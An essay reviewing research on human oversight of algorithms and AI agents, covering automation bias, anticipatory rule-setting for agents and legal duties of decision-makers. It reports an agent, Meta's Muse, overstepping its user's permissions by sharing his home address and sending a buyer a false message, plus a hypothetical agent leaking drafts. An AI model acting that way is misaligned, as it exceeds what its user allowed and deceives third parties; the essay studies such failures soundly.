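Agencies often publish how frequently staff override a system, because this is easy to count. Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate whether a man who has abused a woman will do so again. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. Officials later gave the New York Times about the same figure, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The newspaper also found a judicial review of 98 killings of women by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment. The software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

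The override rate alone can't establish that the officers were rubber-stamping, though they may have been. If 5 per cent of scores are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 50 in 1,000. The mediocre reviewer in the example above overrides 39 in 1,000, and about half of those overrides are mistakes. The 55 deaths are evidence that low scores can be terribly wrong. To judge the officers, we would also need to know which scores they raised and what happened to those women.

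*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied both overrides and outcomes in 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant until trial. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

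A lenient judge sees more missed court dates and new arrests than a strict one simply because they release more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from what happened when more lenient judges released similar people.

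Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by overriding at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, addiction and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

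This is the best field evidence for Green's second step, though the setting was poor for human judgement. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything from the defendant that wasn't in the report. The word "cannot" is also too strong, since about six of the judges plainly could.

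By contrast, child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, showed little automation bias, but they also got little benefit from their risk-scoring tool. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Some teams, chosen at random, saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would later be removed from home. These teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they explained it away, for example by pointing out that the tool relied too much on a family's history. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

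Green also mentions an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. It seems that reviewers differ widely in how well they catch errors, and that an agency can't know in advance how well its own will do.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Competent reviewers may lose skill after working with AI. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of this in doctors. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who looked for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without the tool in the three months afterwards.

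The study, published in August 2025, compared two periods without randomising anything, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused it.

A later Norwegian trial did not find this loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28 per cent of patients before they had the tool and 27 per cent after it was removed. The beginners improved while they had the tool, and without it they did no worse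 than at the start. However, the tool had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The trial included only six of them, so it could also have missed a modest loss.

It is still uncertain whether this kind of skill loss happens, but even a small loss would matter. In the first benefits example, if the reviewer's catch rate fell from 40 to 36 per cent, review would add more errors than it removed. An agency that measures its reviewers only in the first month would miss that decline.

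### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, used the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. Unlike in a responsibility gap, people do blame someone, but they blame the wrong person or blame that person far too much.

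Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department had adopted it despite considerable opposition.

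At an error rate like that, almost any reviewer would pass the formula's test, because there are so many errors to catch. The formula only measures whether review is better than no review, not whether anyone should be using the system. Green's complaint is that a promise of review stops people from asking that second question. The detective still deserves blame, as do the chief and the companies. Arresting someone based only on the output of a system that is wrong 24 times out of 25 is bad police work, whoever bought the system.

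Organisations can also promote an algorithm as reliable, then point to human review when critics object. Green reports that Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Sometimes, though, the system shields the person from blame. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that judges may have felt safer because a mistake would no longer be theirs alone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), notes that people may also be afraid to override a system that later turns out to have been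 right. The benefits official therefore has an incentive to sign the cleaner's case, even after reading the payslips. If signing proves to be a mistake, part of the blame falls on the software, whereas an official who keeps paying someone who turns out to be cheating bears the blame alone.

### What might make reviewers better

Of the ways to help reviewers catch errors, better screen design has the best evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Three other language models chose the colour of the light. Using models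 to help doctors check another model should work as long as the models make different mistakes.

Green cites experiments in which reviewers did better when the recommendation was withheld until they had formed a view. But the dermatologists all answered before seeing the tool's answer, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the tool contradicted.

Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from AI that provided explanations. Both results make sense if explanations mainly make people more willing to follow the AI. When the AI is usually right, that willingness raises the average score but makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

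Selective review can leave fewer errors than reviewing every case. Suppose the office reviews only 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, chosen because two wages were paid in one month or the records are odd in some other way, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer catches 12 errors and wrongly overturns one or two correct recommendations. About 39 errors remain, compared with 49 after reviewing everything, for a tenth of the work. This works only if somebody can pick out the risky cases, and errors that nobody anticipated will go through unseen. The experimental support for selective review is indirect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better when they divided a task between them, but they warn that this is a correlation.

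An agency could also seed the queue with test errors, invented cases whose right answers it knows. The researchers did this with the doctors, and it would let the agency measure *d*. Adding invented cases that the software got right would let it measure *f*. A manager would then know whether review was working, instead of guessing from the override rate. Seeding might also keep reviewers alert, since they would expect to find errors. The trials with planted errors did not test that, so for now there is stronger support for using seeding to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it.

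There is little direct evidence that more time or authority helps reviewers catch errors, though both seem obviously good. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the pathology experts follow wrong advice more often, but it did make their errors larger. The EDPS illustrates the risk of too little authority with England's exam regulator, which used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. But authority is not enough by itself, as the case of the bail judges, who had plenty of it, shows.

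Some defenders of human review would say that judging it by accuracy misses the point, because reviewers serve other purposes. A person can listen to the cleaner, explain the decision, and see that a rule makes no sense in her case. Green accepts much of this, and argues that decisions that depend on ethics and context need human judgement. The error formula does not fit such decisions, because it assumes that someone already knows the right answer. But the cleaner gets these benefits only if the reviewer considers her case. An official who signs four hundred recommendations in a day provides none of them, and the signature makes the decision look like a person's, which she might find harder to challenge than a machine's.

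### Proving that review works first

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency may not use an algorithm for important decisions until it has justified that use in writing and a democratic body has approved it. Green does not want governments to give up on algorithms or to let them run alone.

The agency would first have to show that society should not rule out the use altogether, as Green thinks it should for facial recognition by police. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mostly on software, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it. In cases between these, people should decide alone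 unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Any plan that relies on reviewers also needs evidence that they can catch errors. Green suggests testing a system with lay volunteers, then with practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would also examine a report on the system and could refuse to approve it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

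A council can rubber-stamp a report as easily as an official can rubber-stamp a recommendation. Tests on lay volunteers may also mislead, because crowdworkers seem to show much more automation bias than experts. But the proposal relies only on the claim that people often fail to oversee algorithms well, and that nobody can tell from a job description whether they will fail. That claim is better supported than the stronger one that people can't oversee algorithms, and it is enough to put the burden of proof on the agency.

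The benefits office could run the test without much difficulty. It could take a thousand old cases, establish the right answers from payslips, and have its own officials review the software's recommendations at the speed it plans to require of them. If they catch two in five false matches and wrongly overturn one in fifty sound recommendations, the minister would know before any letters go out that an official's signature offers little protection.

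## Oversight of AI agents through rules set in advance

The benefits office can test its officials on old cases because its software makes one recommendation per claimant, and each recommendation is right or wrong. An AI agent, by contrast, pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, such as sending messages or making purchases, and the result can be bad even if a reviewer would have approved every action.

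Baum and colleagues explain the problem with an example they call the Secretary Agent. A professor who leads a research group has an agent that sorts her mail, sends routine replies, books meetings, turns down unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. If she spends thirty seconds approving each of forty items an hour, approvals take up a third of her day, and she might as well answer much of the mail herself.

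She could instead let the agent work, then read a summary on Friday. But suppose six people ask for a manuscript her group hasn't published. Each time, the agent has a decent reason to send it, because the person is a fellow researcher and the manuscript bears on what they are discussing. By Friday, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would have allowed, and she can't get it back. A summary that says "31 attachments sent" might not reveal the problem.

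As a compromise, the professor could approve only the actions that matter, but then somebody has to decide beforehand which actions those are. That decision is part of anticipatory oversight, in which people set an agent's rules and limits, and the conditions under which it must ask a person, before it acts. This resembles a commander's control over a weapon before launch, except that the professor can change the rules every week. Baum and colleagues want anticipatory oversight to complement ordinary review, since the rules also determine when someone has to step in.

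### What is left for a supervisor to do

The idea owes much to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied remotely operated undersea machines in the 1970s. When a machine takes over a process, its operator becomes a supervisor, a role Sheridan called supervisory control. He divided the supervisor's work into five functions:

1. plan the task;
2. teach the computer the plan;
3. monitor what the machine does;
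4. intervene when something goes wrong;
5. learn from the result what to do better next time.

The professor plans and teaches when she writes the agent's instructions, and she learns when she reads what it did. Watching the agent as it works is impractical because it acts so quickly, and people are also bad at watching automation for long. Baum and colleagues therefore shift most of the effort to planning, teaching and learning.

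A good manager does much the same with a human secretary, but the secretary also learns from colleagues. The professor can also ask the secretary why a thesis defence matters and judge from the answer whether the secretary understands. Baum and colleagues think that people have no equally reliable way to convey the distal reasons behind single actions to an AI agent, so the professor has to write them down. They may underrate language models, which have learned a lot about how universities work. But even if the agent guesses the professor's values correctly, nobody can check its work against them unless she has stated them.

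### A sample agenda

Baum and colleagues call the written statement a normative agenda. It sets out what the agent is for, what it may do, which values should guide it when the rules run out, and when it must ask. The professor's first version might read:

- Purposes: Answer routine mail within a day. Keep Tuesday and Thursday mornings free for writing, even if some replies are late as a result.
- Authorisation boundaries: You may accept, move or decline meetings and send published papers to anyone. Send an unpublished draft only to its co-authors. Never promise money.
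- Considerations: Good relations with our collaborators matter more than speed. Confidential work stays confidential even when a friend asks for it.
- Escalation triggers: Ask me first if a journalist writes about our own research, if you can't tell whether a paper is out, or if a message mentions illness or a complaint.

This would have kept the manuscript from spreading. But in the first week, the agent declines nine of twelve requests from students and only four of twenty from everyone else. Each refusal is reasonable by itself, because students tend to ask at short notice, when a collaborator or a journalist has already taken the slot. The professor considers supervising students so central to her job that it never occurred to her to write it down. No trigger applies, because declining a meeting is routine.

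She finds this out only if she sorts the week's refusals by who was asking. This check is the inspection phase of a cycle that also includes specification, when she writes the agenda, and action, when the agent works under it. She then adds two rules to the agenda. The agent must hold Wednesday afternoons for students until the day before, and it must ask her before it declines the same student twice in a month. She could also test the new version on last month's mail before she relies on it. Baum and colleagues call the process a spiral because each round should make the agenda more detailed. Some rounds take a day, and others start only when her job changes.

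The agenda will never cover every case. For example, a rule that lets the agent turn down unsolicited press requests would also let it turn down an old collaborator of the professor's who writes in as a journalist. The professor can add an exception for this case, but other exceptions will be needed. Baum and colleagues therefore want agendas to contain reasons as well as rules, so that an agent can handle cases the rules miss.

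This returns much of the judgement to the agent, which has to recognise that a casual two-line message comes from a student in trouble. Baum and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Kilov and others, in which language models did well on tidy moral examples but struggled to pick out what mattered among many irrelevant details. The more an agenda relies on reasons, the more the professor needs to review how the agent interpreted them.

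### Four failures and who answers for them

An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Training can dispose the agent to respect the rule about drafts, which Baum and colleagues call alignment. A component inside the agent's software can check every attachment (internal containment), and the university's mail server can block anything in the drafts folder from being sent to outsiders (external containment). Baum and colleagues expect most agents to need all three.

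They then distinguish four ways in which the arrangement can break down.

| Failure | What it could look like for the professor | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda leaves out or misstates something her role requires | She never mentions students | The professor |
| Translation: the system can't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | She writes that students come first unless a grant is due, but the software accepts only a ranked list of contacts | The provider |
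| Compliance: the agent does not act on the agenda | The rule about drafts is in the system, and the agent sends one to an outsider anyway | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda | She skips the Friday review, or the log is too long for anyone to read | The professor if she skipped it, the provider if the log is unusable |

More than one of these can contribute to the same harm. Baum and colleagues hold that the professor and the provider can then each be fully answerable, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide.

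Finding out which failure occurred is harder. The professor knows only that a draft has leaked. To determine whether the rule was bad or the agent ignored it, someone needs the agenda as it stood that day, a record of how the software stored it, and the agent's log. The provider will probably hold most of this, and it has an interest in finding that the professor's instructions were unclear. Without access to those records, she could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure over which she had little control.

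### A careful user whose agent still does harm

Suppose the professor has done everything well. Her agenda allows the agent to send drafts only to co-authors, she has tested that rule, and she reads the log every Friday. One night, someone who has broken into a co-author's account asks for the latest draft, and the agent sends it. A rival group then publishes the results first, and a doctoral student loses the credit for two years of work.

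Although the agent followed a reasonable agenda, Baum and colleagues think the professor must still answer to the student. They call this strict moral answerability, a duty to give one's reasons to the people affected, whether or not one was at fault. It resembles strict liability, except that the professor owes an explanation instead of money. She might justify the rule by saying that co-authors need drafts. Or she might admit that the rule had a gap and offer the excuse that nobody could have expected her to see it. Blame becomes possible only if she can do neither.

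The philosopher David Shoemaker's view of answerability leads to the opposite conclusion, that the professor is not answerable for the leak. For Shoemaker, people answer for a harm only if it reflects their judgement and they had an opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against what they did. The professor was asleep, and her policy needed no correction. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a leak, so she had the kind of opportunity that answerability requires.

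Kiener's reply explains well why the student can go to the professor and not to some stranger. It also fits how people treat ordinary mistakes. If the professor had sent the draft herself, the student would expect an explanation, and it would be odd if delegating the task let her avoid giving one. But many others had earlier opportunities too, including the co-author who chose a weak password and the university's computer department. Baum and colleagues limit the group by holding that a person answers only for the kinds of harm their role required them to guard against. They accept that this may still leave more people answerable than necessary, and they think the problem of deciding the order in which these people should answer is manageable.

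Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, find too little accountability where Baum and colleagues find plenty. They argue that no single actor controls every link in an agent's chain of actions, that agents act faster than people can step in, and that existing law assumes humans make decisions one after another. When something goes wrong, they conclude, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Medsker and Virmani also consider remedies, which Baum and colleagues mostly set aside. The student, for example, could receive full explanations from three people and still have no way to recover what she lost.

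### Agents that shop and send email

Ordinary consumers now have agents much like the professor's. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. A dot has its own computer, works in the apps its user connects and keeps working between conversations. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user recently bought, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, can shop, send emails and plan trips. The Guardian reported that people had downloaded Muse 3 million times by late September.

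The permission settings of these products cover the purposes in an agenda, since users give the agent goals in ordinary language, and they cover its boundaries fairly well. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a new dot that at first had access only to its own computer and asked for each further tool when a task required it. Muse needs separate permissions to connect to a shop, read the inbox and make a purchase, according to *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026). *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains that users can also give it particular messages without giving it access to their whole inbox.

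The companies chose the most prominent escalation triggers in both products, and these depend on the type of action. Meta says that every purchase needs its own approval. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that users of OpenAI's digital wallet review the items and the total, then confirm with a security check such as a fingerprint. So an agent has to ask even before it buys a packet of batteries. Other approvals cover much more than a single action. Once a user lets a dot sign in to a website, it stays signed in until the session ends, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

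Considerations are the weakest part. OpenAI lets users set Custom Rules, and Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* advises them to write some before they start. Its opening example separates finding a better internet deal from signing up for it, which sets a boundary but gives no reason. OpenAI also says that a dot learns how its user likes to work, so it may pick up some of the user's values that way. But users can hardly correct a value if they don't know the dot has inferred it.

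It is also hard to inspect what an agent has done. Voorhees's dot kept a list of recent activity, but in October users could not search its long conversation. To check whether the dot had been neglecting somebody for a month, a user would have had to scroll back and count.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods. This would be closer to an agenda, because standing terms would replace separate approvals. But a limit of $50 per purchase would still let an agent spend $1,500 in a month on thirty purchases, and only a limit on total spending would prevent this.

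### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, a man in Toronto asked on Facebook Marketplace whether a keyboard was still for sale. Muse, Meta's AI agent, was acting for the seller, Matt Robb. It agreed on a price and sent the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, wrote that he was outside, and received the reply "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the arrangement. The buyer gave up after about twenty minutes. The Guardian reported the case, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays its account.

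According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, Robb had switched on a standing permission for Marketplace messages but expected Muse to ask again before anyone came to his home. He said he had entered the address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers, and that Muse had also accepted low offers without asking.

The case could involve any of the four failures. If the setting clearly covered arranging a pickup, Robb specified too little, although few people would expect permission to answer messages to include permission to invite strangers. If the setting didn't let him say "reply, but ask me before anyone visits", it was a translation failure. If Muse had such a rule and broke it, it was a compliance failure. Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent", but an agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what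 its rules were. Robb also says he received no notice of the sale, so he had no reason to inspect anything until the buyer had gone home.

Under strict answerability, Robb owes the buyer an explanation even if he did nothing wrong, because a seller should not leave people outside an empty flat. He gave one a day later, writing that Muse "literally took control of my Facebook marketplace". That is an excuse, and a fairly good one if the setting misled him. Meta also owes both men an explanation for what the setting permitted and for a message to the buyer that contained a false statement.

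### Luck and the appearance of control

Two professors could write the same agenda for their AI agents, but only one might have a co-author whose account is hacked. Treating the professors differently seems unfair, since they differ only in luck. Baum and colleagues answer that both had the same duty to guard against leaks, and that bad luck doesn't make a reasonable agenda faulty. They admit that their account redistributes moral luck without removing it, because a professor now depends on luck for her agenda to cover the cases that come up, rather than for her agent to act well.

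This answer protects the unlucky professor from unfair blame as long as people judge the agenda by what she could have known when she wrote it. That is difficult after a leak, because the missing rule looks obvious and people soon go from saying "her agenda didn't cover this" to saying "her agenda was inadequate". Keeping dated versions of the agenda, with her reasons for each rule, would help her defend herself. Unlike the lucky professor, she still has to face an angry student.

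The more serious objection is that the framework could create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce an agenda, a log and a schedule of reviews without changing anything its agents do. Baum and colleagues concede that their framework does not prevent this, but say it makes the pretence easier to detect. A tester could apply the counterfactual test by reversing one of the professor's rules and running the same week of mail again. If the agent behaves the same way, the rule has no effect on what it does.

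That test would expose a system that ignores its agenda, but it would not help a user who never wrote one. Baum and colleagues say that the cycle requires regular attention and that a person without support will fail at it even if the software is sound. The professor has a professional reason to keep going, but someone who wants a cheaper internet bill will probably accept the default settings. In that case the company has written most of the agenda, and it seems right to hold the company responsible for most of it.

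In 2026 tests, agents acted outside the limits people had set for them, and monitoring agents is getting harder. Baum and colleagues think that deployed agents do not yet meet their conditions in any demanding sense, and conclude that organisations should keep them out of high-risk uses until they do. Holding back an agent that sells keyboards would be excessive, but if the benefits office wanted an agent to write to claimants, collect their payslips and stop their payments, it would have to wait until someone had shown that changing a rule reliably changes what the agent does.

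## Deliberative authority of the person who decides

Rules set in advance can make an agent stop and refer a decision to a person, but they don't determine what that person should decide. The benefits software might refer the case of the family who really did earn slightly too much to an official, who must decide whether to stop their payments in December or recover the money slowly. The official has no mistake to correct, and the family may want to know the reasons for the decision.

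In the deliberative authority frame, a single judge, doctor or official forms a view of the case, weighs the AI's advice as one reason among others, decides, and gives reasons. Under human oversight, the AI's output stands in practice unless someone objects, even if the formal rules say otherwise. If an AI recommends stopping a family's payments over a debt and nothing seems wrong with the recommendation, an overseer lets it through, but a decision-maker still has to ask whether it justifies stopping the payments when the debt is small and the rent is due.

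If AI software recommends a stop because the records disagree, and the official already knows this, treating the recommendation as a further reason counts the same fact twice. The advice adds something only if it reflects facts the official has missed or gives the official reason to reconsider the ones already known.

### Three ministers

A minister has the power to let seriously ill prisoners go home early. An AI system reads each prisoner's file and recommends an answer.

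Suppose the minister reads every file and recommendation, and has adopted every recommendation for two years. Like an override rate, this record alone doesn't show that she is rubber-stamping. An aide could test whether she is by planting a recommendation that overlooks something important, such as the fact that a prisoner has no home to go to. She is deciding if she notices the omission and asks about it, but not if she has privately resolved to follow the system whatever it recommends, however carefully she reads.

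A second minister adopts the system's advice without reading it. Her best defence is that she studied the system's record beforehand and found it better than her own, much as people trust a weather forecast without checking the pressure chart. Relying on the system may be sensible, and she can answer for that choice. But she has made no decision about the prisoners themselves, so if one asks why she refused him, she can only say that she trusts the software.

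A third minister writes her decision before she opens the advice, and never changes her decision afterwards. The decision is plainly hers, and the frame doesn't require her to use AI at all. But she hasn't weighed the advice, and if it mentions a new diagnosis that she overlooked, she has used her authority badly. She would do better to write down a provisional view, read the advice, and then decide.

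### What English law asks of a decision-maker

Long before AI advice existed, English judges established that when Parliament gives a power to a particular person, that person generally may not hand it to somebody else. Since the wartime case *Carltona*, courts have let officials act in a minister's name, because no minister could decide everything. That exception is based on officials answering to the minister and the minister answering to Parliament, so it is doubtful whether it extends to software.

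A minister can also give a power away by always deferring to someone. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused to let a company dig gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A minister who decides always to follow an AI system seems to be in the same position.

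English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes do, and courts often require them where fairness demands it. Reasons let the person affected see whether an appeal is worthwhile, and they let a court check the decision. Officials who write out their reasons may also find that a conclusion looks weak on paper. They lose this check if an AI system drafts the decision letter before they have thought about the case, and the letter may contain excellent reasons that played no part in their decision.

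Decision-makers must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. This duty to inquire comes from *Tameside* (1977), a dispute over grammar schools. A newly elected council wanted to keep selective schools that its predecessor had planned to abolish. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the old plan, saying the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords ruled that he had no adequate basis for thinking so.

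*AI in local decision making*, a guide by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies this duty to AI. An authority that cannot explain where a key input came from, or how good it is, may have trouble defending a decision based on it. The official who stopped the cleaner's payments had only a score and the words "undeclared earnings", but could have phoned for her payslips. Courts usually let decision-makers judge how much to inquire and intervene only when that judgment was irrational, so the cleaner might not win a challenge. But the duty may require more inquiry when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case which suggests that the Home Secretary must inquire more thoroughly than people had thought before some decisions to detain migrants.

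If an AI system reliably finds relevant facts that officials miss, an official who refuses to consult it may also breach the duty to take reasonable steps to be informed.

### Whether anyone has a right to a human decision

These duties apply once the law has named a person to decide. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines whether a person affected by a decision can insist that a human make it, as Article 22 of the GDPR partly allows. The paper focuses on state decisions about welfare and criminal justice, and concludes that a general right to a human decision has no sound basis.

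People design every such system and choose its data, so a right to some human involvement would always be satisfied. Huq therefore takes the right to mean that a person judges the case after the machine has classified it. The motivating example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq considers four grounds for giving everyone such a person:

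- Accuracy. Where people and machines can do the same predictive task, machines often make fewer errors, and human review can add some. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled.
- The interests of the person affected. She may want to take part, or have facts to offer. But a hurried official who looks over her failings may humiliate her more than a machine would. She may hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to that.
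- The way the state acts. It should have reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq answers that designers put reasons into a system before it meets anyone, that many official acts come with no reasons at all, and that human officials generalise too.
- Effects on society. Human decisions can slow down a heavy-handed state and let the law develop case by case. But an individual right is a poor tool for this, because it works only when scattered people happen to use it.

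Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", based on sound data and consistent with due process, privacy and equality. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the existing right has failed to achieve any of its aims, and wants the law to foster human agency by other means. Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer.

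However, bad human decisions don't by themselves justify handing the task to machines. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that arguments from human error overlook the emotional and moral side of making decisions about people. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process. This seems closer to what Taylor needed, which was for somebody to hear that her background check was wrong, no matter who had run it.

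Huq doubts that hearing people individually helps much. Appeals would attract people whom the machine rightly refused but who argue well, and the reviewer could not easily tell them from people it wrongly refused. Huq also argues that new facts can't change the result when the law fixes in advance which facts count. The first point is fair, so an appeal has to test evidence and not rely on sympathy alone. The second fails in the cleaner's case. The law counts only her monthly income, but the office has measured it wrongly, so correcting the error could change the result. Huq would fix the data for everyone, which the office should certainly do, but that may come too late for her to pay this month's rent.

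Huq also concedes that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component. Many questions that courts and tribunals settle have one, as does the choice about the family in December. But this limit depends on what machines can do, and Huq wrote in 2020. Language models now discuss such choices fluently. Anyone who wants to keep those decisions for people needs a reason that would hold even if machines made them well.

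### Someone who can answer

Perhaps the reason lies in what decision-makers owe to the people they decide about:

1. A person whom a decision seriously affects has a claim to reasons from someone who can answer for them.
2. An AI system cannot answer for reasons in that sense.
3. So a person must make the decision.

Juries are a counterexample to the first premise. An English jury can convict someone of murder without giving reasons, and few people think this violates the defendant's rights. One could reply that the defendant has had a public trial, that the judge explains the sentence, and that a higher court can hear an appeal. These safeguards partly substitute for reasons. The premise is therefore better read as a strong presumption, which the state can meet in other ways if it makes enough effort, though it usually makes no such effort when it sends a benefits letter.

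The second premise depends on what answering for a decision involves. Somebody who answers for a decision explains it, listens to objections, changes it if the objections are good, and takes the consequences if it was indefensible. A language model can already do some of this. It may write a clearer letter than a tired official, and it can revise its recommendation when the cleaner sends her payslips. Its explanation may not describe what really produced the recommendation, but people misreport their own motives too. However, today's systems cannot take the consequences, because being switched off is no penalty for them and an apology they write commits nobody to anything. The premise therefore holds for the systems that agencies use today, and better explanations would not change that.

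Yet the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which show only that some person must answer for the decision. People often answer for decisions that others made. Ministers answer for the decisions of officials they have never met. The head of the benefits agency could adopt the software's reasons as her own, defend them in public, and resign if they proved indefensible.

To rule this out, the argument needs a further premise, that people can answer for reasons only if they have weighed them. This premise is false for many facts. A doctor can answer for treating a patient based on a blood test that someone else ran, as long as the doctor has grounds to trust the laboratory. The premise is more plausible for judgements of value. If the family asks why recovering a small debt mattered more than their December rent, telling them that the system is reliable doesn't answer the question, because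 they are asking why anyone thinks the debt matters more.

So the argument supports reserving value judgements about particular people for humans, while questions of fact can go to whichever person or system answers them most reliably. Where a legislature has already weighed the values and left no discretion in individual cases, software could apply the rule, as Korean law allows, and the legislators would be accountable for it.

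### A doctor who is right less often

Reserving decisions for people seems hardest to justify when AI makes them much better. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, a system that imitates a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, argue over them and choose tests. The test used 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each began with a short summary, and the doctor or the AI had to ask for further findings and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. The AI was right in 83 per cent of cases, according to Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Physicians were right in 36 per cent when they could use textbooks and internet searches, and in 22 per cent when they could not. On more ordinary emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

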